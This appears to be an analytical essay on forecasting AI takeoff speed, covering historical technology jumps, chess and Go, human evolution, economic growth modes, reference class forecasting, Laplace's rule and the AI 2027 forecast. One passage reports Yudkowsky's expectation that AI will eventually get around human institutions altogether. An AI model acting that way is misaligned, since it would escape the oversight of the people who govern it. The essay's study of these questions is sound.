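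AI research may contain a similar threshold. If AI can do all but one step of a project, a person still has to do that step, and the project can't go faster than that person. Once AI can do the last step, that limit disappears, even if AI's underlying skill has improved only slightly. Forecasters could watch for this by tracking the steps that AI still fails at.

The nuclear case is harder to apply to AI. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half to twice the power of TNT for their weight, or two doublings. The first nuclear weapons added about 11 more at once. To explain the jump, Grace points to a newly discovered source of energy, a physical threshold (the critical mass) and a sudden rise in spending. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. AI companies already spend huge sums on an approach they know works, so a sudden rise in spending is less likely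 to cause a jump in AI, but an unexpected discovery still could.

Even this example is disputed. In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, an online discussion, one participant argues that producing enough uranium and plutonium was part of the technical progress, so the physics of the explosion doesn't fully explain the suddenness. Another objects to choosing a metric and time window to fit a narrative. AI Impacts found a clear jump in the energy per weight of explosives but not in their cost-effectiveness, so a huge jump in capability can come with a much smaller improvement in value for money.

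Whether a trend contains large jumps seems to depend on what it measures. The 16 trends in product features, such as ship size, contained 32 large jumps, while the six that came close to measuring a product's main purpose, such as the amount of cotton a person could clean in a day, contained none. This suggests that progress is smoother in whatever people are trying hardest to improve, but six trends is a small sample. If each independently had a 39% chance of containing a large jump, the rate across all the trends, there would be about a 5% chance that none of them did.

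Fifteen of the 38 trends also had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 superconductor, for example, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. This is a reason not to assume that a jump at Claude Mythos Preview must have been a one-off. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking.

AI Impacts considered the default chance of a large jump quite low, and found the arguments that AI is an exception "uncompelling, but not decisively so". That seems fair for a single general measure of capability. The low default chance is less reassuring for particular abilities, because AI has so many that a few may jump even if each one rarely does.

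### Chess and Go

Chess provides evidence from AI itself. Between 1984 and 2018, the rating of the best program on a Swedish computer-chess list never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress at the previous rate. Progress was so even that Grace singles out 2008, when the best program was only four years ahead of the trend.

Steady progress can still feel sudden to the people playing against it. On the Elo scale used in chess, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of

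1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Suppose a program gains 50 Elo points a year and starts 200 points below the world champion. Eight years later it is 200 points above, and its expected score against the champion has risen from 24% to 76%. Ten years before that period it would have scored under 2%, and ten years after it over 98%. More than half of the rise in expected score over these 28 years happens in the middle eight, although the program's rating rises at the same rate throughout.

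Progress in Go was much less even. In the early 2010s, the best programs needed a head start of about four stones to beat strong professionals. In October 2015, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 with no head start. Five months later it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs. By the Elo formula, that is a lead of about 1,080 points. A chess program gaining 50 points a year would need more than 20 years to improve that much. This comparison is rough because an Elo point may not take the same effort in both games.

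Hardware explains part of AlphaGo's leap. The version that beat Fan Hui ran on more than a thousand processors, far more than most rival programs had. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* quotes an AI Impacts project list on which Go progress, adjusted for hardware, is marked as a particularly important case to check.

Yudkowsky emphasises that AlphaGo contained little that was new compared with earlier AI, yet it broke the trend. On this view, a small technical step can produce a large gain in ability. But Go programming had been a small field, and DeepMind brought far more money, staff and computing power to it than anyone had before. Several rich companies are already competing to improve general-purpose language models, so there is no longer a similar opening there. A better parallel would be a skill that developers have neglected and then suddenly decide to train.

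We can't learn much about impact from either game. Programs have been better than any human at chess since the early 2000s, and this has mainly affected chess players.

### The step from apes to humans

Yudkowsky's best-known historical argument comes from human evolution. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how Yudkowsky's dispute with Christiano grew out of an older one with the economist Robin Hanson, and how Christiano took over the gradualist side in 2018.

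Humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor about six million years ago, which is recent by evolutionary standards. Yudkowsky argues that chimpanzees have nearly all the machinery in a human brain but far less than a tenth of the human effect on the world. Natural selection improved our ancestors' brains for tasks such as chipping stone tools and outwitting rivals, and the same brains later proved capable of nuclear physics. So there must be designs for which a small improvement produces a vast range of new abilities, and AI developers might find one.

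A nuclear reactor shows the kind of threshold Yudkowsky has in mind. The chain reaction dies out if each neutron leads on average to 0.999 more, but it keeps growing in an almost identical reactor where each neutron leads to 1.001 more.

Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to produce technology. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, which quotes his reply, calls this the changing selection pressures argument. Chimpanzees that were slightly better at science or at passing on knowledge would have gained little from it, so simple and powerful improvements could go unused for millions of years. AI developers, by contrast, try to make every model as useful as they can, so they should find such improvements while their models are still weak, and the gains should arrive gradually. This argument fits AI Impacts' finding that trends were smoother for measures of a product's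 main purpose.

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* splits the reply into two claims. It assigns 50% confidence to the first, that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and 30% to the second, that people will continually pursue every simple, powerful change to their AI. If the two were independent, there would be a 15% chance that both hold. The post calls these estimates very rough, but it gives good reasons to doubt each claim.

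Culture may be almost worthless until several other skills are in place. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p and passes it on. The chain breaks after an expected 1/(1 − p) attempts, which is 10 at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. When accuracy is already high, small improvements therefore make knowledge last much longer, even if selection favours culture all along. The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent whose errors ruin a long task, so smooth gains in reliability could rapidly increase the length of task it can finish.

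AI researchers can also overlook good ideas for a long time. Many dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized them in the 1969 book *Perceptrons*. If an idea's value grows with the available compute, a late discovery produces a bigger jump than an early one would have. Developers now watch each other so closely that a decades-long oversight seems less likely, but at the current pace of progress even a delay of a few years would matter.

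*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs* rejects the comparison. Evolution passed on genes, and almost everything an animal learned during its life died with it. Culture removed that bottleneck by letting each generation build on what the last had learned, so the sudden acceleration that followed isn't surprising. AI training doesn't start from scratch with every small change to the learning process, so it has no such bottleneck. This is a strong objection to using the size of the human jump as a forecast. A smaller version of the bottleneck might remain, though, if AI agents lose much of what they work out on each task.

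The human case also concerns impact more than capability. People with roughly modern brains lived as foragers for most of the past 300,000 years, and farming began only about 10,000 years ago. Yudkowsky replies that 10,000 years is very short by evolutionary standards, and that the equivalent delay in AI might be a month. But that estimate depends on treating AI development as analogous to evolution rather than to human history, which is part of what Christiano disputes.

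### Only successful histories have historians

A selection effect also makes it hard to learn from our own evolution. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines the argument that engineers can probably build human-level intelligence because blind evolution produced it. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000, every civilisation that looks back will find that it evolved on its own planet.

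In an illustration borrowed from Hanson, someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only about the successful attempts. One lock takes an hour on average and another would take a million years. In the successful attempts, both open after about 0.2 or 0.3 hours, because otherwise the hour would have run out. We can therefore learn almost nothing from these times about how hard the hard locks are.

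The six million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees are also the time taken by a lineage that succeeded. Human intelligence may have evolved that quickly because the step was easy or because our ancestors were extraordinarily lucky. Both explanations are consistent with Yudkowsky's claim that a small change in design has huge effects. But AI developers searching for such a change would be more likely to find it soon if the step was easy.

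How much we can learn from the fact that we evolved depends on an unsettled question about probability. Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were a random sample from all observers of the relevant kind. The fact that we evolved then doesn't favour the view that intelligence evolves easily over the view that it is hard to evolve, since all observers would find that they had evolved in either case. Under the self-indication assumption, we should also favour theories on which more observers exist. This makes it overwhelmingly more likely that intelligence evolves easily, even before we consider any fossil evidence, and many people find that hard to accept.

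Without that assumption, researchers need evidence that would look different if intelligence were hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom suggest looking at animals outside our line of descent. Octopuses use tools and have good memories, although their last common ancestor with us was a worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows and elephants are clever too. Complex learning therefore probably didn't require extraordinary luck once animals had nervous systems. No other lineage has reached human-level intelligence, but humans may have prevented that by reaching it first.

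Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one "hard step" in our evolution has probably occurred since our common ancestor with chimpanzees. A hard step is one that would normally take longer than the Earth stays habitable. On planets where all such steps succeed, they tend to be spread across the whole available time. If our evolution required seven of them over four billion years, and the last produced humans, the chance that any other fell in the final six million years is only about 1%.

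This makes it less likely that a long series of extremely improbable steps separates ape-level from human-level intelligence. We can't use it to estimate how fast developers would get from one to the other, and a single hard step could still delay them.

### Hanson's growth modes

Economic history offers only a few transitions. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) fits curves to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. Hanson's preferred version has three periods of steady exponential growth and adds the growth of animal brains as an earlier comparison.

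| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 152 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |

If the next growth mode speeds up growth by one of these three factors, the world economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. This argument assumes that another mode will come and that its speed-up will resemble the earlier ones. *A note on historical economic growth*, though sympathetic to forecasts of explosive growth, says there are no very strong reasons to expect any particular pattern.

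Even if we grant the assumptions, three speed-ups don't justify such a narrow range. Treated as independent cases, they give a 95% prediction interval for the next doubling time of about three days to eight weeks. Excluding brain size, which isn't economic output, leaves only two speed-ups and widens the interval to between about 50 minutes and 12 years, which includes the possibility of no speed-up.

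The number of modes is uncertain too. Hanson also fitted a sum of four exponentials, with an extra mode between farming and industry that doubled output every 58 years. It matched the data almost as well (average error 1.8% against 1.7%), but it implied that the next doubling time could be anything from about two and a half weeks to four years. Hanson's summaries have varied accordingly. A June 1998 announcement in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998) gave a range of one month to four years, while in the abstract of a later version of the paper, Hanson wrote that history "weakly suggests" the new mode's doubling time would be measured in days.

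The dates are even less reliable. If industry had lasted for as many doublings of output as foraging or farming did, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Using brain growth as the comparison instead gives a date of 2072.

Hanson tested the models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The four-mode version predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the next century, and it grew 37-fold. The preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth. The four-mode result is impressive, but industrial growth was well under way by 1900, so the test shows that the model could extend an existing mode, not that anyone could have predicted industry from foraging and farming.

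The preferred version has since predicted growth poorly. It put the midpoint of the transition to industry in 2020, which implied growth of about 5.7% a year at that point, halfway between the farming and industrial rates. Growth in the current doubling has been 3.5% a year or less.

The underlying data are also poor. For most of the two million years, economists infer output from population, and the earliest population figures are guesses from genetic evidence. One commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had modelled this history, wrote that "the data are so bad" that mathematics may add little to verbal debate. Growth within a mode may not even be exponential. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive*, found that productivity across countries and periods grows by steady amounts rather than steady percentages.

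### A cause instead of a pattern

Some economists explain the same history as continuous acceleration. More people had more ideas, better ideas raised output, and higher output supported more people. Open Philanthropy reports that such models fit long-run growth well and also explain why it stopped accelerating. Around 1880, people in richer countries began to have fewer children as output rose. This broke the loop, and growth has been roughly constant since about 1900.

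This is a better basis for comparison with AI because it identifies a cause. If AI can do research, more output can pay for more AI researchers, which might restore the loop without population growth. For the loop to sustain itself, AI must replace human researchers widely enough and research must stay productive enough. The argument doesn't require a past pattern to recur every few doublings.

Fitting an accelerating curve without asking what causes the growth has a poor record. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population that reached infinity on November 13, 2026. Hanson's best-fitting hyperbola for economic output reached infinity in 2004. In both cases, the feedback driving growth weakened long before the date when the curve reached infinity.

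Histories of economic growth are evidence about technology's impact. They show that the world economy's growth rate has risen sharply at least twice, more than a hundredfold with farming and by a factor of dozens so far with industry, so a constant growth rate isn't a law of nature. They don't measure what any single technology could do, and AI capabilities could speed up or stall years before the change appeared in growth data.

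### Ideas get harder to find

Easy discoveries tend to run out, and any research loop has to overcome this. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) compared the growth of several industries with the research effort behind it. Research productivity, meaning growth per researcher, had fallen in nearly all of them, including farming, medicine and computer chips. By the mid-2010s, doubling chip density every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the American economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

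Falling research productivity alone doesn't settle whether AI research can speed itself up, though people sometimes take it as evidence that it can't. The number of chip researchers rose 18-fold, or about four doublings. Over the same four decades or so, chip density doubled about 21 times, or roughly five times for each doubling of research effort. If better chips had increased the research effort on chips in proportion, progress would have accelerated, because acceleration would have required more than one doubling of output per doubling of effort.

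The whole economy is on the other side of that line. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year, doubling every 35 years, while the research effort needed to sustain that growth doubles every 13. Income therefore doubles only about 0.4 times for each doubling of research. Returns to research in other software fields were mostly between these two figures, and it isn't obvious which industry AI most resembles.

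The contrast also shows that capability can grow much faster than its economic impact. Chip density can double many times while incomes rise slowly, because much of what people buy depends little on chips. A fast feedback loop in AI research could coexist with ordinary economic growth for the same reason.

### How fast can people adopt it?

Electricity took decades to change how factories worked. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they didn't supply half until about 1920. Factory owners had built their plants around a single steam engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Replacing the engine with one large motor saved little. The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and changed the factory's layout, which many did only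 when they built a new factory.

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, predicts that AI will follow a similar course. It argues that in safety-critical fields, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. One of its examples is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in its developer's tests, but in practice it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

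Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, extend the argument to much more capable AI. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. For example, AI might discover drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years. They also ask whether better testing methods and reformed regulation could shorten such delays.

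This is a persuasive account of why AI's effects may lag behind its abilities. Yudkowsky also thinks regulation and bureaucracy will keep AI from doubling the economy in four years, so he thinks Christiano's economic test is the wrong one. But he expects AI eventually to become capable enough to get around human institutions altogether, while Kapoor and colleagues expect institutions to keep shaping what AI can change. We can't resolve this disagreement by studying past technologies such as the steam engine and electric motor, because they couldn't plan their own adoption.

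The slow adoption of earlier technologies is weaker evidence about how fast AI capabilities will improve than about how fast AI will spread through the economy. An AI company can use a better training method as soon as its own staff trust it, without running a clinical trial or persuading customers. AI research may therefore be among the first kinds of work to change, even if work in hospitals and factories is among the last.

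Kapoor and colleagues have a separate reason to doubt a rapid takeoff in capability. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. If the missing skill is research judgment, which is hard to check automatically, AI companies could have very capable assistants for years and still depend on people to choose what to work on. But the evidence for this gap comes from current models, and a few better models could overturn it much faster than a factory owner could rebuild a plant.

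## How can a probability be drawn from very few cases?

The histories of other technologies give forecasters a handful of loose comparisons, which often support different forecasts. To get a probability from them, a forecaster has to decide which past cases count and how much weight to give each. Planners have a good method for doing this with railways and bridges, but for AI the result depends heavily on choices that forecasters can't settle with the data.

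### The outside view

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman put together a team in Israel to write a school textbook on decision making. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, he recalls asking the members to write down how long the rest of the work would take. Their guesses ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. About 40% had never finished, and the others had taken seven to ten years. The expert had known this but had still guessed about two years, like everyone else. The team finished eight years later, and nobody ever used the book.

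The team had taken an inside view, predicting from the details of its own plan. An outside view starts from the base rate, which is what happened in similar past cases. Kahneman recommends using the base rate as an anchor and adjusting it for what is known about the current case. The expert rated the team slightly below average, so its forecast should have been slightly worse than the base rate. Kahneman calls the outside view's accuracy in this case a fluke and defends the method on more general grounds. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argue that decision makers tend to see each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past.

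*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes how the British government turned the idea into a procedure called reference class forecasting. Planners choose a class of similar finished projects, work out how far those went over budget, and add enough to the new budget to cover the risk.

| Type of project | Finished projects in the class | Extra budget for a 50% risk of overrun | Extra budget for a 20% risk |
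|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 172 | 15% | 32% |
| Rail | 46 | 40% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 23% | 55% |

In 2004 the promoters of a tram line in Edinburgh estimated its cost at about £320 million, a base cost of £255 million plus a 25% allowance. Consultants applied the 57% from the table to the base cost and got £400 million, without needing to predict what would go wrong.

The method works here because planners have dozens of finished projects, built in much the same way, with overruns measured on the same scale. A fifth of the 172 road projects went more than 32% over budget. If the projects are independent, the true share is probably within about six percentage points of 20%.

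Business forecasters can have far more data. *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (2024) used an algorithm to pick the 1,073 cases most comparable to Amazon from a pool of 109,792. Analysts had predicted that Amazon's sales would grow 14% to 23% in a year. Only about one in five of the comparable firms had grown by at least 23%.

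Flyvbjerg had much less data for IT systems, with no probability distribution, only a recommended addition of anywhere from 10% to 200%. Flyvbjerg also gives two warnings that apply to AI takeoff. The outside view may miss outcomes more extreme than any in the past, and a good reference class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies.

### The reference class problem

Any case belongs to many classes, which can have very different base rates. Suppose we want to know whether AI will eventually make the world economy grow at least ten times as fast as it does now. AI models are software products. Many economists also consider AI a general-purpose technology, one that changes many industries, as electricity did. AI might also start a new growth mode, as farming and industry did.

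| AI as | Past cases | Share that raised growth tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| A software product | Spreadsheets, search engines and many thousands more | 0% |
| A general-purpose technology | 24, on a list by the economist Richard Lipsey and two colleagues | About 8% |
| A change in growth mode | Farming and industry | 100% |

The 8% figure is based on assuming that domesticated plants caused the speed-up in growth that came with farming, and that the steam engine caused the one that came with industry. Both assumptions are generous. The 100% figure is circular, because farming and industry are in the class only because growth sped up. To use that class, a forecaster has to decide how likely AI is to belong in it, which is the original question.

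The data don't show which row to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem and have usually seen it as a problem for defining probability as a frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that other accounts of probability, including the one that treats probabilities as degrees of belief, face versions of it too. So a forecaster can't avoid the problem by calling the number a personal judgement.

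A narrower reference class would be more relevant, but the narrowest one, completed AI takeoffs, is empty. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, find that statistical tools can reduce the problem of choosing a class for someone who makes many predictions at once, as an insurer does. The tools can't solve it for an individual case, and there may be only one AI takeoff.

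### Laplace's rule

Even an event that has never happened can have a probability above zero. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. Laplace assumed that each trial succeeds with the same unknown probability p, and that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally plausible at the start. After s successes in n trials, the plausibility of each value is proportional to p^s × (1 − p)^(n−s). The chance that the next trial succeeds is the average of p, weighted by plausibility:

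∫ p^(s+1) (1 − p)^(n−s) dp / ∫ p^s (1 − p)^(n−s) dp,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. Since ∫ p^a (1 − p)^b dp = a! b! / (a + b + 1)!, almost everything cancels, which leaves

chance of success on the next trial = (s + 1)/(n + 2).

This is the success rate we would get by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

Forecasters have applied Laplace's rule of succession to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at no greater cost. If each year since 1956, when AI became a research field, counts as a trial, there have been 70 failures and no successes, so the chance of AGI next year is 1/72, or about 1.4%. After n failures and no successes, the chance of at least one success in the next k trials is k/(n + k + 1), which gives about 9% over the next seven years.

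Instead of a year, a trial could be a doubling of the compute used to train the largest AI model. Figures in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) imply about 59 such doublings between 1956 and 2020. The table assumes two a year since then, which brings the total to 71. A trial could also be a doubling of all the research effort put into AI so far, which the table assumes has happened every seven years.

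| One trial is | Trials so far | Trials in the next seven years | Chance of AGI next year | Chance within seven years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 70 | 7 | 1.4% | 9% |
| A doubling of training compute | 71 | 14 | 2.7% | 16% |
| A doubling of research effort | 10 | 1 | About 1% | 8% |
| A doubling of research effort, if it now doubles every year | 10 | 7 | 8% | 39% |

Counting research effort gives nearly the same answer as counting years as long as effort keeps growing at a steady rate. If AI labour counts as research effort and the total starts to double every year, the seven-year chance rises to 39%. All four rows use the same record of failure. The differences come from what the forecaster assumes drives progress, and Laplace's rule can't determine which assumption is right.

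### Semi-informative priors

Davidson objects mainly to the starting point of Laplace's rule. Before any trials, the rule gives the first one a (0 + 1)/(0 + 2), or 50%, chance of success. In 1956 it would have implied a 91% chance of AGI within ten years. Counting months instead of years would have raised that to 99%, even though the research would have been the same. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, so a sensible forecaster would have started with a much lower probability.

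Davidson's alternative keeps the structure of Laplace's rule but lets the forecaster choose the starting point. If the first trial has a 1/N chance of success, then after n failures the chance for the next one is

1/(N + n/v).

The higher the number v, which Davidson calls virtual successes, the less each failure lowers the forecaster's initial estimate. Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v is 1. Davidson keeps v at 1 but prefers an N of about 300. After 70 years without AGI, the chance of AGI in the next year is then 1/370, or 0.27%, about a fifth of the chance under Laplace's rule.

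The 300 comes from four reference classes. Davidson calls the result a semi-informative prior because he bases it on this general knowledge and leaves out everything about how AI systems work.

| Reference class | Suggested chance of success in the first year | Davidson's view of its relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; 1/300 is a conservative estimate and 1/50 an optimistic one | Most informative |
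| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

Mathematical conjectures are the class with the best data, but Davidson considers them the least like AGI. The limit of 1/100 is a check on the whole method, because assigning higher chances to every transformative technology that scientists are working on would mean expecting an implausible number of them each decade.

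With these inputs, the chance of AGI by 2036, as of 2020, was 4% when a trial was a year, 8% when it was a 1% increase in total research effort, and 15% when it was a 1% increase in the compute of the largest training run. Davidson gave each version an initial weight of 30% and kept 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. Versions in which AGI was more likely to arrive before 2020 then lost weight because it had not arrived. For example, if two versions start with equal weights, and the chance of no AGI by 2020 was 50% in one and 25% in the other, their weights become 67% and 33%. The combined forecast was 8%, but other inputs that Davidson found reasonable gave forecasts from 1% to 18%.

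One reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, Epoch AI's guide to Davidson's report, objected that AGI has no clear "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability. Davidson agrees that AI research isn't really a series of identical trials. He defends the formula as a way to spread probability over how much effort AGI might take, and finds that models in which researchers must complete several steps in sequence give similar answers after about 50 years. The defence is fair, but those models agree with the formula partly because they, too, leave out how many steps remain.

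That omission has become more serious because, between 2020 and 2026, language models went from GPT-3 to systems that can finish tasks that take people about a working week. The calendar-year version counts those years only as six more failures, which lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 2.6%. A forecaster who has watched that progress has good reason to raise the probability instead.

Davidson says that the more people trust evidence about how AGI might be built and how fast researchers are getting there, the less they should rely on the prior. Nobody would use such a prior to predict a phone's release if the manufacturer had already announced the date. Evidence about AI is much less conclusive, but it can still outweigh the prior. Evidence that is 100 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't would raise a prior of 4% to 81% and a prior of 15% to 95%, so the choice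 between years and compute would no longer matter much. If the evidence were only twice as likely, the results would be 8% and 26%, and the choice would still matter a great deal.

Open Philanthropy's own reports gave different timelines. According to a comment on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, its study of how much compute AGI might need gave a median of about 30 years. The commenter recalls that the semi-informative prior gave a significantly later date, and that a subsequent model of takeoff, in which AI speeds up AI research, gave a significantly earlier one.

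### Patterns or causes?

Hanson and Yudkowsky have argued for years over how far to trust the outside view on AI. Hanson thinks people rely too heavily on detailed theories, partly because such theories let them show off what they know. People can nearly always find a reason why the current case is an exception, as investors did during the dotcom boom. A theory of an unprecedented event also rests on concepts that nobody has tested against results. Hanson prefers concepts that have helped explain past growth, even if they leave out much of what is special about AI.

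Yudkowsky accepts the outside view for familiar tasks. His essay *Planning Fallacy* cites a study of Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline. They finished one day before it, as they said they usually had with similar work. But in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky objects to people using the phrase "outside view" to end an argument. Ending an argument this way would be reasonable if repeated experiments had settled the exact question in dispute, but none have for AI takeoff.

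Yudkowsky's best argument is that extrapolating from past cases depends on the same causes still operating. A student's next essay will probably be as late as the last one because the same person with the same habits is writing it. Human brains did the research behind all past economic growth, but AI would do much of the research in a takeoff. If the old pattern of growth depended on human brains, we have little reason to expect it to continue.

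Hanson is right that confident theories about unprecedented events deserve suspicion, and forecasters should widen their ranges to reflect this. But Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about which past cases to use, because we need some idea of what causes the outcome to tell whether a case is similar in the ways that matter. A track record, which Hanson demands, is still a good test of causal theories. A theory of how AI speeds up research should also predict things we can check within a year, such as how much faster a laboratory will improve after its staff get a better model.

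Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, complains that the two sides often aren't discussing the same thing. “Outside view” originally meant reference class forecasting, but Kokotajlo found people also using it for extending a trend, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, deferring to experts or markets, and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. Kokotajlo roughly guesses that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. The other methods benefit from a scientific reputation that reference class forecasting earned with large samples and close comparisons. Kokotajlo therefore wants people to drop the term and name the method they are using.

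A critical reviewer replies under the essay that people misuse many useful words, and that asking what someone means would be enough. Another reader still finds it helpful to distinguish arguments based on patterns from arguments based on mechanisms, but agrees that calling Hanson's growth modes an "outside view" overstated how strong the reasoning was. That criticism seems right, since Hanson had only three earlier speed-ups to work with, compared with Flyvbjerg's 172 roads.

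### Several classes with explicit weights

A practical compromise is to use several reference classes, state the weight on each, and reserve some weight for the possibility that none fits. The invented numbers below show how a forecaster might estimate the chance that self-sustaining acceleration in AI research begins by the end of 2030.

| AI is most like | Weight | Chance if so | Contribution to the forecast |
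|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier software | 40% | 5% | 2% |
| Earlier general-purpose technologies | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| Earlier changes in growth mode | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| None of these | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **20%** |

Half of the forecast comes from the row with no past cases behind it. If the forecaster lowered the chance in that row from 50% to 10%, the total would drop to 12%. Kokotajlo criticises forecasts that are just a sum of methods weighted by intuition, and this one is open to the same criticism. The weights are still intuitive when written down, but other people can then see which ones matter and replace them.

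Stating how much weight each source gets also makes double counting easier to spot. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reviewed a forecast by Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky and asked for these weights. Six of the nine pieces in the forecast's summary table concerned Open Philanthropy's own analyses, so the nine were probably not separate opinions.

The forecaster should then multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio of any new evidence, as in process tracing. Suppose METR examines a second laboratory and finds that it has also doubled its pace. The forecaster thinks there was a 60% chance of this finding if self-sustaining acceleration is coming by 2030, and a 30% chance if it isn't, since new training methods could also have caused it. The likelihood ratio is 60/30, or 2. A forecast of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, and doubling them gives 1 to 2, or 33%.

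Under the same assumptions, the forecast should fall to 12.5% if METR finds no doubling, because that result has a 40% chance if acceleration is coming and a 70% chance if it isn't. It would be inconsistent to raise the forecast if METR finds a doubling but leave it unchanged if METR doesn't.

The finding also changes the weights on the classes. It was more likely if AI resembles earlier changes in growth mode, or nothing on the list, than if AI resembles earlier software. The weight on "none of these" therefore rises from 20% to 25%, and the weight on earlier software falls from 40% to 35%.

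Many forecasters would have expected this striking result even without a takeoff, which limits how much it should raise the forecast. The forecast rises from 20% to 33% if the result had a 30% chance without a takeoff, but only to 23% if it had a 50% chance. Going from 20% to 90% would take a combined likelihood ratio of 36, or slightly more than five independent findings that each have the original ratio of 2.

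A doubling at a third laboratory would be weaker evidence, because that laboratory might have copied the second. Suppose that, given the earlier finding, a doubling at the third laboratory had an 80% chance if self-sustaining acceleration is coming and a 60% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.33, so the forecast should rise from 33% to 40%. A forecaster who treated the third laboratory as fully independent would double the odds again and reach 50%.

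## How have forecasts built on so few cases fared?

The AI Futures Project, whose forecasters include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, has updated its forecasts in public often enough for others to check how well forecasting from so few cases works. It published a detailed takeoff forecast in April 2025. By November 2026 it had lengthened its timelines once, shortened them three times and graded many of its own predictions.

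### The 2025 forecast

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described an imagined takeoff in which a fictional company automates coding in March 2027 and has superintelligence by December. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explained the numbers behind it in *Takeoff Forecast*. For each milestone, they estimated how long human researchers would need to reach the next one without AI or extra computing power, and then how many times faster AI would make the work.

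| Milestone | Speed-up from AI | Human-only time to the next milestone | Median date (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 times | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 times | 19 years | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 times | 95 years | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 times | | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) |

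Four years of human work would take about four months if the speed-up rose from 5-fold to 25-fold. But no company had reached any of these milestones, so the inputs were largely guesses. The 80% interval around the 95-year estimate ran from 2.4 years to a million years. For the first step, four outside forecasters gave a median of 0.55 years, nearly twice the 0.3 years that Kokotajlo and Lifland got. In December 2025 the two added a note that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgment, because there wasn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

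The AI 2027 team's mode, or single most likely year for takeoff, was 2027. Its median, the date with even odds of takeoff before or after it, was later because takeoff could come decades after 2027 but only a year or two before it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication, and others on the team had later medians. A takeoff in 2029 would therefore not by itself show that the team's probabilities were bad.

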